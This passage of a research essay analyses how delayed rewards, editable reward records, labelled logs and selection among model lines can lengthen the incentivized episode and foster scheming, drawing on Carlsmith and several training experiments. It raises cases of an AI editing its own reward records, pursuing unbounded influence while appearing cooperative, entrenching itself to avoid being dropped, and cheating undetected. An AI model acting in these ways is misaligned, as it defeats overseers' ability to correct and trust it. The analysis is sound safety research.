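Laboratories would have a good reason to work this way, because the provisional reward keeps training fast and the edits teach the system to plan further ahead, which makes it more useful. But near-term results are easier to train on, and a laboratory racing its competitors might not bother to go back over old sessions.

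A laboratory could do much the same thing without a policy of editing rewards. Suppose an engineer traces September's flaw to the filter and adds the January session to a collection of mistakes for the research system to learn to avoid. Training on that collection makes the January proposal less likely, just as a lower reward would have. The incentivized episode for that proposal then extends to September, even if everyone at the laboratory believes that each session is rewarded the same day.

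Editable rewards also create a new target, the reward records themselves. While the January entry stays open, a system that gained access to the records in May could raise its own January score. A series of poor results would then count as a success if it ended with the system controlling the records. This gives a reward-seeking system a reason to edit its score, but not a system whose only goal is good filters, because changing the record doesn't improve the filters. However, an edit to the reward reinforces whatever in the system led to the higher final score, and that might be either motive.

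### Training the next model on labelled logs

The laboratory can also leave the January system alone and use its records. It stores the logs of many research sessions, waits for the June results, and labels each log according to how the successor turned out. It then trains the next research system to imitate the logs labelled as good. The update is:

θ_new ← θ_new + α · L · ∇ log π_new(a | s)

Here L is 1 if the session led to a good successor and 0 if it didn't. The subscript marks the weights and policy of the new model. The formula has the same form as the policy-gradient update, with L in place of the return minus the baseline. June's result still determines which actions become more likely, even if the laboratory describes this as ordinary training on examples of good work.

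The difference is which model's weights change. The January system may have been retired in April, and nothing that happened in June changed its weights, so training put no pressure on it to develop goals about June. June's scores do change the new model's weights, although that model took none of the actions that led to them.

Carlsmith's definition concerns one model and the consequences of that model's own actions, so it does not quite fit this case. It seems sensible to say that the laboratory has lengthened the incentivized episode for a series of models rather than for any single one. Each new model inherits the habits of earlier models whose successors turned out well. If lenient filters did better in June, the next research system starts out inclined to propose them, much as if it had earned the reward for proposing them itself.

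The new model also learns to imitate everything else in the good logs, including the pointless directory listings. If a session produced a good successor by letting test questions into the training text, it would also get the label 1, and the new model would learn to do the same. The laboratory could reduce the problem by reading the logs before training on them. It has until June to drop any suspicious log before that log affects a model, whereas a provisional reward changes the model immediately.

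### Keeping or dropping whole model lines

June's score can affect which systems the laboratory keeps, even if no one uses it to calculate an update. Suppose the laboratory runs eight lines of research systems, each of which helps train its own successor. In June it keeps the lines whose successors did best and drops the rest. This doesn't change any system's weights, but it determines which sets of weights the laboratory continues to use and copy. The choice depends on all the work each line did up to June.

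Carlsmith illustrates this kind of outer loop with an admittedly unrealistic example. A thousand agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, a strategy video game, and learn as they go. The designers keep whichever agent does best in the last game. If an agent could improve its last game by sacrificing an early one, the designers' choice would favour that agent, even if the inner loop scored every game separately.

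The pressure is real but may be weak. Choosing one line out of eight provides at most three bits of information, and choosing one agent out of a thousand provides only about ten. A gradient update, by comparison, gives a direction in which to adjust each of billions of weights. Carlsmith expects that looser outer loops, such as researchers trying several learning algorithms and keeping those that work, are usually weak enough to ignore when estimating the chance of scheming. That seems right for a laboratory that produces a few large successors a year, but one that repeatedly selected among many small research systems would have more reason to worry.

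Repeated selection can also depend on later results than any single round appears to. Suppose one line has a habit that lowers its successor's score by one point this June but adds three points next June. If the laboratory keeps the best four of eight lines, the line may survive the first round and win the second. Selection would then have depended on consequences 17 months after the January session, although the laboratory compared only the latest scores each time. A line that scores too low this June is dropped before next year's results appear, so the pressure towards those results is weaker than the pressure towards this year's.

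### Three possible goals

Three hypothetical research systems have different goals. The first system's goal is a good score for the session, the second's is a good June successor, and the third's is influence over the world with no end date. The table shows which goals each use of June's score directly rewards, assuming the laboratory uses no results after June's evaluation.

| Use of June's score | Good session score | Good June successor | Influence without end |
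|---|---|---|---|
| Update the stored January weights | Only where it goes with a good June score | Yes | No |
| Edit a provisional reward | Yes, until the edit | Yes, after the edit | No |
| Train the next model on labelled logs | Only where it goes with a good June score | Yes, but only in the next model | No |
| Keep or drop model lines | Only where it goes with a good June score | Yes, but weakly | Only as far as it helps the line survive the choice |

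The system whose goal is a good session score earns less late reward when January's small test and June's evaluation favor different choices, as they do with the strict filter. The more often the two differ, the more strongly training selects against that goal. If they nearly always agree, a late reward trains the system in almost the same way as a reward based on the small test.

"No" in the last column means that no event after June can affect the training, but the training still may not remove such a goal. A system that wanted endless influence might work hard on the June successor because laboratories keep and trust systems that do good work. It would then earn the same reward as a system that only wanted a good successor, so the updates could not distinguish between them. Carlsmith treats how a model might come to have such a goal as a separate question.

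Model lines need the qualification in the table because survival is a kind of influence. A line that makes itself hard to replace by June, perhaps because its code is used throughout the laboratory, is more likely to be kept even if its successor is mediocre. A laboratory that looked only at June's scores would not reward this, but in practice a laboratory choosing which system to drop would probably also consider how much trouble dropping it would cause.

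### What discounting changes

Designers who worry about long incentivized episodes might hope to shorten them by lowering the discount factor γ. With one step per day, a reward that arrives 180 days after the session keeps γ¹⁸⁰ of its value, which is about 16% if γ is 0.99 and about six billionths if γ is 0.9.

This matters a great deal when the late reward competes with an early one. Suppose the laboratory rewards both measurements of the two filters, giving the January points the same day and the June points 180 days later.

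| Discount factor γ | Strict filter: 2 + γ¹⁸⁰ · 1 | Lenient filter: 1 + γ¹⁸⁰ · 3 | Filter that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | Lenient |
| 0.99 | 2.16 | 1.49 | Strict |
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Strict |

The two filters tie at a discount factor of about 0.996. Below that, the early point outweighs the later ones, and the system learns to do well in the small test even though this makes the successor worse.

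The result is different if June's score is the only reward. The strict filter then yields a discounted reward of γ¹⁸⁰, and the lenient one yields three times as much, whatever the value of γ. Discounting shrinks both rewards and the baseline by the same factor, so the update still points towards the lenient filter. With γ at 0.99, the step is about a sixth as long as it would be without discounting, and a designer could undo that by raising the step size α.

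Many training programs undo it automatically. They rescale the returns in each batch before they use them:

A = (G − average of G) / (standard deviation of G)

If every return in the batch contains the same factor γ¹⁸⁰, it cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. The strict filter gets −1 and the lenient one +1, as if there had been no delay. Programs often add a tiny constant to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero. Rewards shrunk to billionths of their size could be negligible next to that constant, but this isn't a problem with γ at 0.99.

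So a discount factor can make a research system favour January's test over June's, but the laboratory can't rely on it to keep June's score from affecting training. To prevent that, the laboratory has to exclude the score from both the return and its decisions about which logs to train on and which model lines to keep.

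## Can training reward cross-episode behaviour when nobody intends it?

A laboratory could reward each research session on the day it ends, without counting any later results, and still train a system to give up reward now for the sake of later sessions. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike produced a small version of this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. The training procedure favoured the behaviour by accident, even though the learners in their basic tests were too simple to plan or have goals about the future.

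### When an incentive is hidden

The paper is about learners that change their own future inputs. A news site's recommender, scored on how well it predicts clicks, can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Its designers would regard the second method as cheating.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden* from the learner, even if the designers know about it. On a site where some readers are easier to predict than others, an incentive to drive away the less predictable readers is present. An algorithm that scores each prediction separately may keep this incentive hidden, but a second algorithm that compares whole recommenders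 over a longer period may reveal it.

If a recommender doesn't drive readers away, it may just be too weak to work out which ones to target, so its good behaviour doesn't prove that the incentive is hidden from it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests easy enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

### Two tests for short-sighted learners

In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, both zero on average. Its loss is the square of each error, so the best guess is zero for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. If the first number normally has variance σ² and the second has variance 1, the average loss per round is:

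- σ² + 1 for a learner that always guesses zero for both
- about 1.25 for a learner that always guesses just over 0.5 for the second

The false guess therefore lowers the learner's long-run loss if σ² is above 0.25, but it never lowers the loss in the round when the learner makes it. A learner meant to minimise only the current loss should therefore guess zero.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The learner plays against its own previous action, which it can't see. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next.

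| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns half a point more. But a learner that always defects gets −½ every round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The designers set the discount factor γ to zero so that only the current reward counts. A learner passes the test if it defects. Cooperating fails because it means training has rewarded an effect on a later round, which the designers meant to exclude.

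### Why same-day rewards teach defection

Let p be the learner's probability of cooperating, controlled by a single adjustable number. On average, the policy-gradient update changes that number by:

α · p(1 − p) · (average return after cooperating − average return after defecting)

With γ at zero, the return from cooperating is ½ lower than the return from defecting, whatever happened in the last round, so the update always makes cooperation less likely. If the return also included the next round in full, the difference would be −½ + 1 = ½ in favour of cooperating, and the update would make cooperation more likely.

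Carlsmith was unsure about this argument. In Carlsmith's version of the game, an agent can take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent that usually cooperates has many good days, and Carlsmith wondered whether the unexpectedly high rewards on those days might reinforce the cooperation that led to them. On average, they don't reinforce it. If the agent cooperates 90% of the time, a good day reinforces cooperation nine times out of ten, but each update is small because cooperation is already likely. One time in ten, it reinforces defection, with an update nine times as large. The two effects cancel because the 10 points arrive whichever action the agent takes that day, so only the 1 point for defecting affects training.

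The experiments agree with the calculation. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never pursued the hidden incentive in either test.

This protection fails if an early calculation affects later predictions and training adjusts the calculation to improve those predictions too. Carlsmith gives the example of language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Even if each prediction is called an episode, training also rewards the model for preparing for later tokens, because its calculations for one token feed into its predictions of later ones.

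### Copying whole learners

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate during training. Many learners train side by side with different settings. At intervals, a learner that is doing badly replaces its weights and settings with those of a better one, then changes the settings slightly before it continues. The designers can choose which learners to copy by whatever measure they care about, even one that gradient descent can't optimise directly. The copying is an outer loop around the inner loop of gradient descent.

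In the prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues replaced the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, judged by reward in the last round of each interval. A learner that cooperates with a steady probability p earns, on average:

p − p/2 − ½ = (p − 1)/2

The first p is the bonus from cooperating in the previous round, and p/2 is the reward lost by cooperating now. The result rises with p, so the outer loop copies cooperative learners while the inner loop pushes every learner towards defection.

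Learners trained this way often failed both tests. Failures were more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner to copy. They were also more common when the intervals between copies were short, because copying was then more frequent relative to the inner loop's updates.

Some learners cooperated even when the interval was a single round, although the outer loop's time horizon was then no longer than the inner loop's. The paper explains this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns ½, so the algorithm replaces a second learner with a copy of it. In the next round both defect. The second learner earns ½ because it cooperated in the previous round, while the first earns −½ because it defected. If the example continues for another round, both defectors earn −½ and the algorithm starts replacing them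 with cooperators. A learner's score depends partly on what it did in the previous round, so selecting on the score also selects for a history of cooperation.

In a control experiment, Krueger and colleagues tested the longer time horizon separately by replacing the copying with an outer loop that used policy gradients to maximise total reward over the interval. Learners then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round. An outer loop that adds up rewards over several rounds can therefore lead to cooperation without copying.

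### Cooperation without an outer loop

Q-learning, another common method, keeps an estimate of each action's value and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With γ at zero, the estimate is the average reward that has followed that action. In the experiment, the learner tried other actions 10% of the time.

If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −½, so the learner would defect. But a Q-learner tends to repeat its last action, so cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection usually follows defection and earns −½. An occasional defection among cooperative rounds earns ½ and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the learner switches to defection and starts earning −½, which lowers the estimate again. The estimate for cooperating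 hardly changes in the meantime, because the learner seldom cooperates, so the learner soon switches back.

In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time, with both estimates near −0.07. In the other 20, it learned to defect. The cooperation continued in runs of 50,000 rounds. Krueger and colleagues had set the previous action to "cooperate" and given the learner one artificial memory of a poor result from defecting. Without such a favourable start, it always learned to defect.

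Similar cycles occur between separate learners. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) found that two Q-learners can drift in and out of cooperation because their estimation errors become correlated. The effect disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed.

Such cooperation is probably not stable. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, prove that a learner of this general type, if it explores enough and its estimates become accurate, can settle only on actions that are the best available given its own policy. It therefore can't settle on steady cooperation, because defecting would always earn half a point more. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, show that two Q-learners in a class of games including the prisoner's dilemma eventually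 defect if they keep exploring, though this can take an extremely long time when the discount factor is high. The eventual outcome may matter little to a laboratory, which uses the model it has when it stops training.

### Moving learners between copies of the game

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. Each learner plays in its own copy of the environment and moves to the next copy after every round. A learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the extra point goes to whichever learner arrives next. Under population-based training, cooperating now lowers a learner's score and raises a rival's.

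Context swapping brought failures close to the level of ordinary training in both tests, and all the Q-learners passed. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy didn't work in a more complicated simulation of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article, where a small neural network learns to predict clicks. Showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic, and readers who like what they see visit more often. In 20 pairs of trials, population-based training made the predictions more accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The training only copied learners in this experiment and tuned no settings, so copying alone was enough to cause these effects.

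The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. This suggests a learner has to be fairly capable before it can exploit the incentive, so we may learn little about a stronger system from finding no extra change in a weak one.

Context swapping had no significant effect on how much the readers changed. The copies of the site started with the same readers but became different over time, so a recommender moved to another copy might need to behave differently there. Without population-based training, swapping mainly slowed learning.

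### What happens with language models

No one seems to have published a language-model version of the game against one's past self. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a follow-up post, proposes fine-tuning a language model on the game and counting only the current reward. It warns that results from describing the game in a prompt would be hard to interpret, because the test is for learning algorithms and a finished model might just imitate people. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) sets out a prompting study that measures whether a model will give up tasks it prefers for the sake of a "continuation" of itself. That study could show how a model treats its later selves, but not whether a particular training method caused the behaviour.

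In the closest training experiment, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, copies of the language model Kimi K2.6 played a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors got nothing. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. The experimenters took 16 answers at a time, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. In a group with eight cooperators, a cooperator would average −0.07 points and a defector 1.07. Over 70 training steps, the model learned to defect and its average reward fell.

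*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that language models, unlike small networks, already have human-like social norms before this kind of training starts. Those norms did not preserve cooperation in Kimi. This fits the policy-gradient calculation, because the updates credited each answer with its own score and ignored its effect on the other copies. But all the copies acted simultaneously, so the experiment didn't test whether training rewards investing in a later round.

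Commenters on the Kimi post suggest two changes that could favour cooperation. One is to reward every copy for the team's total. The other is to select whole models by how well each does against copies of itself, which resembles population-based training.

### When a laboratory chooses between model lines

Nobody has run these tests on a research system, so applying their results to a laboratory is an inference. A laboratory that keeps the model lines whose successors did well runs an outer loop similar to population-based training. Suppose a research system spends half a session writing a tool that finds duplicate web pages. Its score for the session falls, so the same-day update discourages such work. But later sessions in the same line use the tool, the successor improves, and the laboratory keeps the line. The laboratory could, for the same reason, keep a line whose sessions leave lists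 of likely test questions, which later sessions slip into the training text.

A rough calculation supports Carlsmith's view that such loops are usually much weaker than gradient descent. Suppose eight lines differ in how often they invest in later sessions, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the laboratory keeps the best four. If the scores follow a bell curve, those four average about 0.73 standard deviations above the mean of all eight. If investing has a correlation of 0.3 with the successor's score, and half the difference between lines survives retraining, one round of selection raises the average rate of investment by:

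0.73 × 0.3 × 10 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 percentage points

In the prisoner's dilemma, by comparison, a thousand average same-day updates with a step size of 0.01 would lower the probability of cooperating from 50% to about 25%.

But gradient descent opposes the outer loop only if investing lowers the session's score. Krueger and colleagues also describe a version of their game in which cooperating doesn't reduce the current round's reward. If a research system can leave useful notes for later sessions without lowering its own score, same-day rewards neither encourage nor discourage the habit. Even weak selection can then increase it, by about 11 percentage points over ten rounds if the lines remain as varied as before. Carlsmith's comparison is therefore less reassuring the less an investment lowers the short-term score.

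Selection would be stronger with more lines, more frequent choices, and more accurate scores. Eight lines compared three times a year are far from the large populations and short intervals that caused the most failures. A laboratory that tested hundreds of small research systems every week and copied the weights of the best would be much closer to those conditions.

Selection also depends on how much each generation of models inherits from the last. Copying weights passes on habits that nobody noticed, while training a new model by the same recipe may pass on fewer. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour designers choose for today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. If so, a habit could survive even when the laboratory trains each generation from scratch.

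Even strong selection may fail to favour research that takes years to produce results. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes population-based training as greedy because it favours learners that are ahead now, which can lead to poor performance later.

Even a few choices by developers can matter if they are based on information that training didn't use. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, developers may decide whether to deploy a model based on held-out tests, examinations of its internal workings, or their impressions from using it. They can therefore reject a model that earned high reward by cheating. But this selection also favours models that cheat without being caught, so whether it helps or harms depends on how good the checks are.

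### Context swapping for research agents

To copy the remedy, a laboratory would have to move research systems between projects, so that none benefited from the tools or notes it had left behind. It would have to move whole model lines. If fifty copies of the same system exchanged projects, the benefits would still go to their own line, which the laboratory would still be more likely to keep. Exchanging projects within a team that shares one reward would also achieve little, since each agent would still gain from anything that raised the team's score.

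A long-lasting tool could also benefit the line that made it, unlike the investments in the two tests, which helped only in the next round, when the learner had already moved on. With eight lines, eight code bases and a hundred sessions between releases, each line would work on every code base about a dozen times, so it would receive about an eighth of the benefit of a tool that remained useful throughout. A memory store shared by all the agents would also let benefits return to the same line, because its notes could reach that line's later sessions wherever they worked.

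Research projects also differ from one another more than copies of a simple game do, so agents would need time after each move to learn an unfamiliar code base. And a laboratory wants some of the behaviour that context swapping discourages. Clear notes, thorough tests and repairs to shared tools take effort now and mostly help later sessions. If a line no longer benefited from doing such work, the laboratory would have to reward the work directly, which means judging its future usefulness before the session ends.

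## What happened when systems were rewarded for the models they trained?

Researchers have tested delayed rewards on a small scale by shortening the inner loop to seconds or minutes, so that the outer loop can learn from hundreds or thousands of trained models. Systems do learn from these rewards, but in several experiments they learned something narrower than the rising reward suggested.

### A model that writes its own training text

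In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built SEAL, a very small version of the two loops. A language model reads a short passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. The inner loop trains a copy of the model on that text, and the copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop rewards the original model for text that made its copy more accurate. For each passage, the model wrote five versions, and the outer loop trained it to imitate the one that helped most. This is the update for labelled logs, with L equal to 1 for the best version and 0 for the others, except that the model that learns from the label also wrote the text. Zweiger and colleagues first tried two more widely used reinforcement learning methods and found them unstable.

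A copy trained on the passage alone answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. Adding the model's own statements raised this to 39.7% before any outer-loop training and 47.0% after two rounds of it. Adding statements written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. The two rounds used 50 passages each and about 500 trained copies in total. Each copy took 30 to 45 seconds to train and test, so running them all one after another would take four to six hours.

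The outer loop had rewarded text for one passage at a time, but its benefit partly carried over to a larger inner loop. When the researchers trained a single copy on text for 200 passages together, outer-loop training produced a gain of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for single passages.

In a second experiment, the model chose how to vary the examples in a visual puzzle and how fast a copy of itself should learn from them. Success rose from 20% to 72.5%. The test consisted of 40 attempts at eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the right settings could solve them. Settings that people had worked out earlier solved all eight.

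In SEAL, how much a text helps depends on the weights of the model that learns from it, so a reward measured on an earlier version may be wrong for the current one. Zweiger and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding only fresh attempts. A laboratory can't do that if it has to wait for a later model to be trained before it can reward a proposal, such as a data filter. The usual correction for changes in the research system adjusts for how likely it now is to propose the filter, but not for whether the filter would still help the next model.

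In SEAL, people wrote the instruction that told the model what kind of text to produce. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let a model write that instruction too. With its own instructions, the model's best accuracy was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best human instruction. The model's instructions also soon became very similar. Showing it its best and worst past instructions helped for a while but could also make new ones converge faster.

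### Better ideas on average, but not better best ideas

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the model Qwen3-30B propose any change to a training program. The model described each idea in words, and an automated system turned the description into code and ran it. In one task, the program trained a language model with 124 million weights for 25 minutes, and the reward was 1 divided by that model's prediction error. In the other, the program trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems for a fixed time, and the reward was the highest accuracy that model reached on a validation set. Ideas that failed to run received no reward.

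The average idea got better, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of 256 ideas in the mathematics task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds of 128 ideas in the second task. By the end of the second task, 119 of the 128 ideas in a round were one of two simple changes, up from 51 at the start. One swapped a standard component for a similar one, and the other averaged the weights of several saved versions of the model.

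The reward encourages this. Suppose a safe idea runs 95% of the time and reaches 49% accuracy, while a bold one runs 30% of the time and reaches 65%. Their average rewards are:

- safe: 0.95 × 0.49 ≈ 0.47
- bold: 0.30 × 0.65 ≈ 0.20

The update favours the safe idea, although a laboratory would happily accept two failures to get one result of 65%. Si and colleagues found that ideas produced with longer reasoning more often failed to run, and the model's reasoning became much shorter during training. They briefly tried rewarding length and penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear gains. Even at the end of training, the average mathematics reward was well below the 0.48 that the unmodified program would have earned. A research system trained this way might learn to reliably make proposals that do no harm without getting better at finding the rare valuable ones.

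The same researchers also ran a search that changed no model's weights. They showed a model the results of earlier ideas and asked it for both variants of the successful ones and ideas unlike any of them. Within ten rounds, this raised accuracy in the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. In the other task, the search cut the time needed to reach a target error from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, though the human record was 2.1 minutes.

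The search used Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 models, which were stronger than the Qwen model in the reinforcement learning experiment, so the results don't show that search beats reinforcement learning in general. The 69.4% is also the best score among hundreds of ideas, measured on the same validation problems that the search used to choose between them, so part of its small lead over the student may be luck.

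At least one project improved its best result by updating the system's weights. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* describes a 14-billion-parameter model that edits a training program and earns reward for lowering the resulting model's prediction error. Its best edit lowered the error by 3.1%, compared with 2.8% for a reference agent from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A second training method lowered it by 1.8%, but that method ran for only 38 steps, while the first ran for 495, so the results are not a fair comparison of the methods.

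### An agent that learned to write training jobs

The project closest to a research system with a successor is probably ai-trains-ai, which a single developer released in July 2026. Danau5tin's *ai-trains-ai trainer agent (LoRA adapter, step 34)* describes an agent, built on a 35-billion-weight model, that receives requests to teach a small model some skill. For each request, the agent writes the practice problems, the rules for scoring answers and the training settings. It submits these once, as a job, before it can see how the training turns out. The inner loop trains a model of 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights exactly as the job specifies, and a hidden test scores that model. The outer loop uses the score to update the agent. Over 54 updates, about 1,750 jobs ran and the reward rose from roughly 0 to a peak of 0.63.

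*AI Trains AI* (2026), a commentary on the project, gives the weights in the reward:

R = 0.35 · V + 0.60 · Q + 0.05 · S

V measures how efficiently the agent got a job through the validity checks, and S measures training speed. Q measures the quality of the job by combining the trained model's score with its improvement over the better of the two untrained models. V and S make up more than a third of the reward and don't depend on how good the trained model is. The agent learned to improve this part of the reward first, so invalid jobs became rarer while the trained models stayed about as poor as before. Q rose only in the second half of the agent's training, from about 0.30 to 0.41.

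The agent also began choosing the larger of the two models more often, going from 42% of jobs at first to 95% later. That was a sensible choice, and the agent could look up both models' starting scores before making it. But a better starting model can raise the final score even if the training is no better, so the rise in Q partly reflects a choice between two models. The agent also changed the training settings more often, going from 21% of jobs to about 78%, but nobody tested which of those changes helped.

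Danau5tin kept one type of task, sorting incident reports, out of training to see whether the skill would transfer. The average reward on it was 0.399 before training and 0.545 after 34 updates, then fell to 0.49 after 54. Each figure comes from ten attempts, and Danau5tin warns that the individual averages are noisy. The released version is from update 34, which had the highest average, and the highest of several noisy averages usually overstates how well that version performs.

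*AI Trains AI* reports that a scoring bug in an earlier run went unnoticed at first. A score for using tools had a weight of 0.4, but the program looked for the tool's name in the wrong place and never awarded those points. The developer's tests missed the bug because they used data in a different format. The reward still rose because training raised whatever the program still counted, so someone looking only at the reward curve would have thought the run was a success. Nothing suggests that the agent exploited the bug. The developer discarded the trained versions, fixed the scoring and started again, and the 54 updates come from the new run. With a five-month wait for each score, a mistake like this could take years to notice.

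A reward based on a before-and-after difference would give no credit for picking a strong starting model. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-R1*, used one in a related experiment. They trained one model to edit the software around a second model, including what the second model sees and which of its actions go through. The reward was the change in the second model's results when it repeated the same tasks with the edited software:

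r = average of (result with the edit − result without it)

This is a difference reward that a laboratory can measure, because the second model's weights stay frozen and the model can repeat the tasks within one training step. Average success on three sets of tasks rose from 44.3% to 53.6%. When the researchers trained the second model first, edits by an editor trained for it still raised success from 59.2% to 64.2%. But the editor doesn't train a successor here, so its results come back much sooner than they would if every edit required a new model.

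### Do quick experiments win?

A research system can often choose between an experiment that takes a minute and one that takes a day. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2026) examined whether training favours the quick one regardless of its merits. The agent, a language model with 3 billion weights, wrote programs for data-science competitions. The reward depended on how well each program's predictions did on unseen data. Many machines ran programs at once, and training updated the agent as results arrived, without waiting for the slowest programs.

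They estimate the number of results from an action a over a training period of length T as:

n ≈ π(a | s) · T / Δt

Here Δt is how long the action takes. If the agent is equally likely to choose a one-minute program and a ten-minute program, the one-minute program produces ten times as many results and so contributes ten times as many updates. To correct this, they multiply each update by Δt, which cancels the division.

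The formula probably overstates the problem. It holds if π is each program's share of the machines' time. If a machine picks a new program only after finishing the last one, quick and slow programs finish equally often in the long run. But quick programs can still change the policy before any slow result arrives, because when a hundred machines start together, only quick results come back for the first nine minutes. Slow programs also hit time limits more often, and then they receive no reward.

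The experiments show the expected pattern. On one text-classification task, the agent's programs became much faster during training, until it settled on a simple model that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower kind of model scored 0.65. With the remedy, the agent found a method that needed more computation and scored 0.67, compared with 0.62 without the remedy. The best programs improved by an average of 3.85%. Running times still fell, partly because the programs that scored well tended to be fast anyway.

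So quick experiments do get reinforced more often, but this does only modest harm when the slow ones finish within the same training run. The gap is much wider in the data-filter example, where January's small test takes a day and June's score takes about 150 days. By June, the small tests have already changed the policy many times. Multiplying June's update by 150 would restore the balance in theory, but it would also multiply the chance variation in that one score, so a single lucky successor could outweigh months of training.

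### Judging an agent by its descendants

Late results can also determine which version of a system to build on, without any change to a model's weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues worked on this in the 1990s with the *success-story algorithm*, for systems that keep modifying how they learn. According to *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), at every checkpoint the algorithm undoes modifications that have not led to a higher long-term rate of reward.

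Suppose a system earns 100 points in its first 100 hours and then modifies itself. Fifty hours later it has earned another 75 points, or 1.5 an hour, so the modification stays. By hour 300 it has earned 180 points since the modification, only 0.9 an hour, so the algorithm undoes it. The algorithm can undo a modification that passed earlier checkpoints, so the evaluation has no fixed end. It also credits a modification with everything that happens afterwards, so it could keep a bad one because of a run of luck.

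Recent versions use coding agents, which consist of a language model and the software around it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), an agent edits its own software to produce a new agent, and the system keeps every agent in an archive. The system chooses which archived agents will produce new ones, favoring those that score higher on a coding test and those that have produced fewer agents so far. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends this by letting the agents edit the procedure that proposes the edits.

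An agent that is good at the coding test may be poor at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore ranks each agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The quantity it wants is the expected score of the best agent that will ever come from this one. Its estimate is simpler:

estimate = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

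For example, agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 4 and 5, for a total of 15 out of 30, or 50%. Agent B passes only 4, but its children pass 7 and 8, for a total of 19 out of 30, or 63%. The older method would favor A as a parent, while the new one usually favors B. The new method chooses partly at random, so that agents with few results are still sometimes chosen.

Wang and colleagues measured how well each ranking predicted the best score among an agent's descendants, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect prediction. To keep the comparison fair, they left the branch containing the best descendant out of the clade's estimate.

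| Ranking | Repairing real software | Programming exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Agent's own score, in an older system called SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Whole clade, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 |

These figures give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without the weighting, the clade's lead on software repair is much smaller, at 0.512 to SICA's 0.444. Each ranking also had its own family tree, so the three were not predicting results for the same agents. The evidence that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how its descendants will perform seems good, but the size of the clade's advantage is less certain.

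The better ranking led to somewhat better agents. After 800 test attempts, the best agent repaired 34 of 60 software problems (56.7%), compared with 32 (53.3%) for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The saving in computing time was clearer, since the search used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. In a longer search on the full set of 500 problems, the success rate rose from 53.2% to 61.4%.

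Ranking agents by their descendants directly favours some edits that lower an agent's own performance but help later agents. An edit that makes an agent worse at programming but better at editing its own software can spread through the tree, which Wang and colleagues regard as an advantage. As with population-based training, the selection acts on copies. It never adjusts the language model's weights, so it can't train the model to favour edits that help its descendants. When the search ends, the system chooses which agent to return based on the agents' own results.

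Two follow-ups from 2026 keep the ranking and change other parts. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes how agents make edits. An agent normally studies one of its own failures, but in this version it can also compare several of its attempts or see how an agent from another branch handled the same problem. Success on the programming exercises rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, compared with 77.9% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine with the same number of tests and edits.

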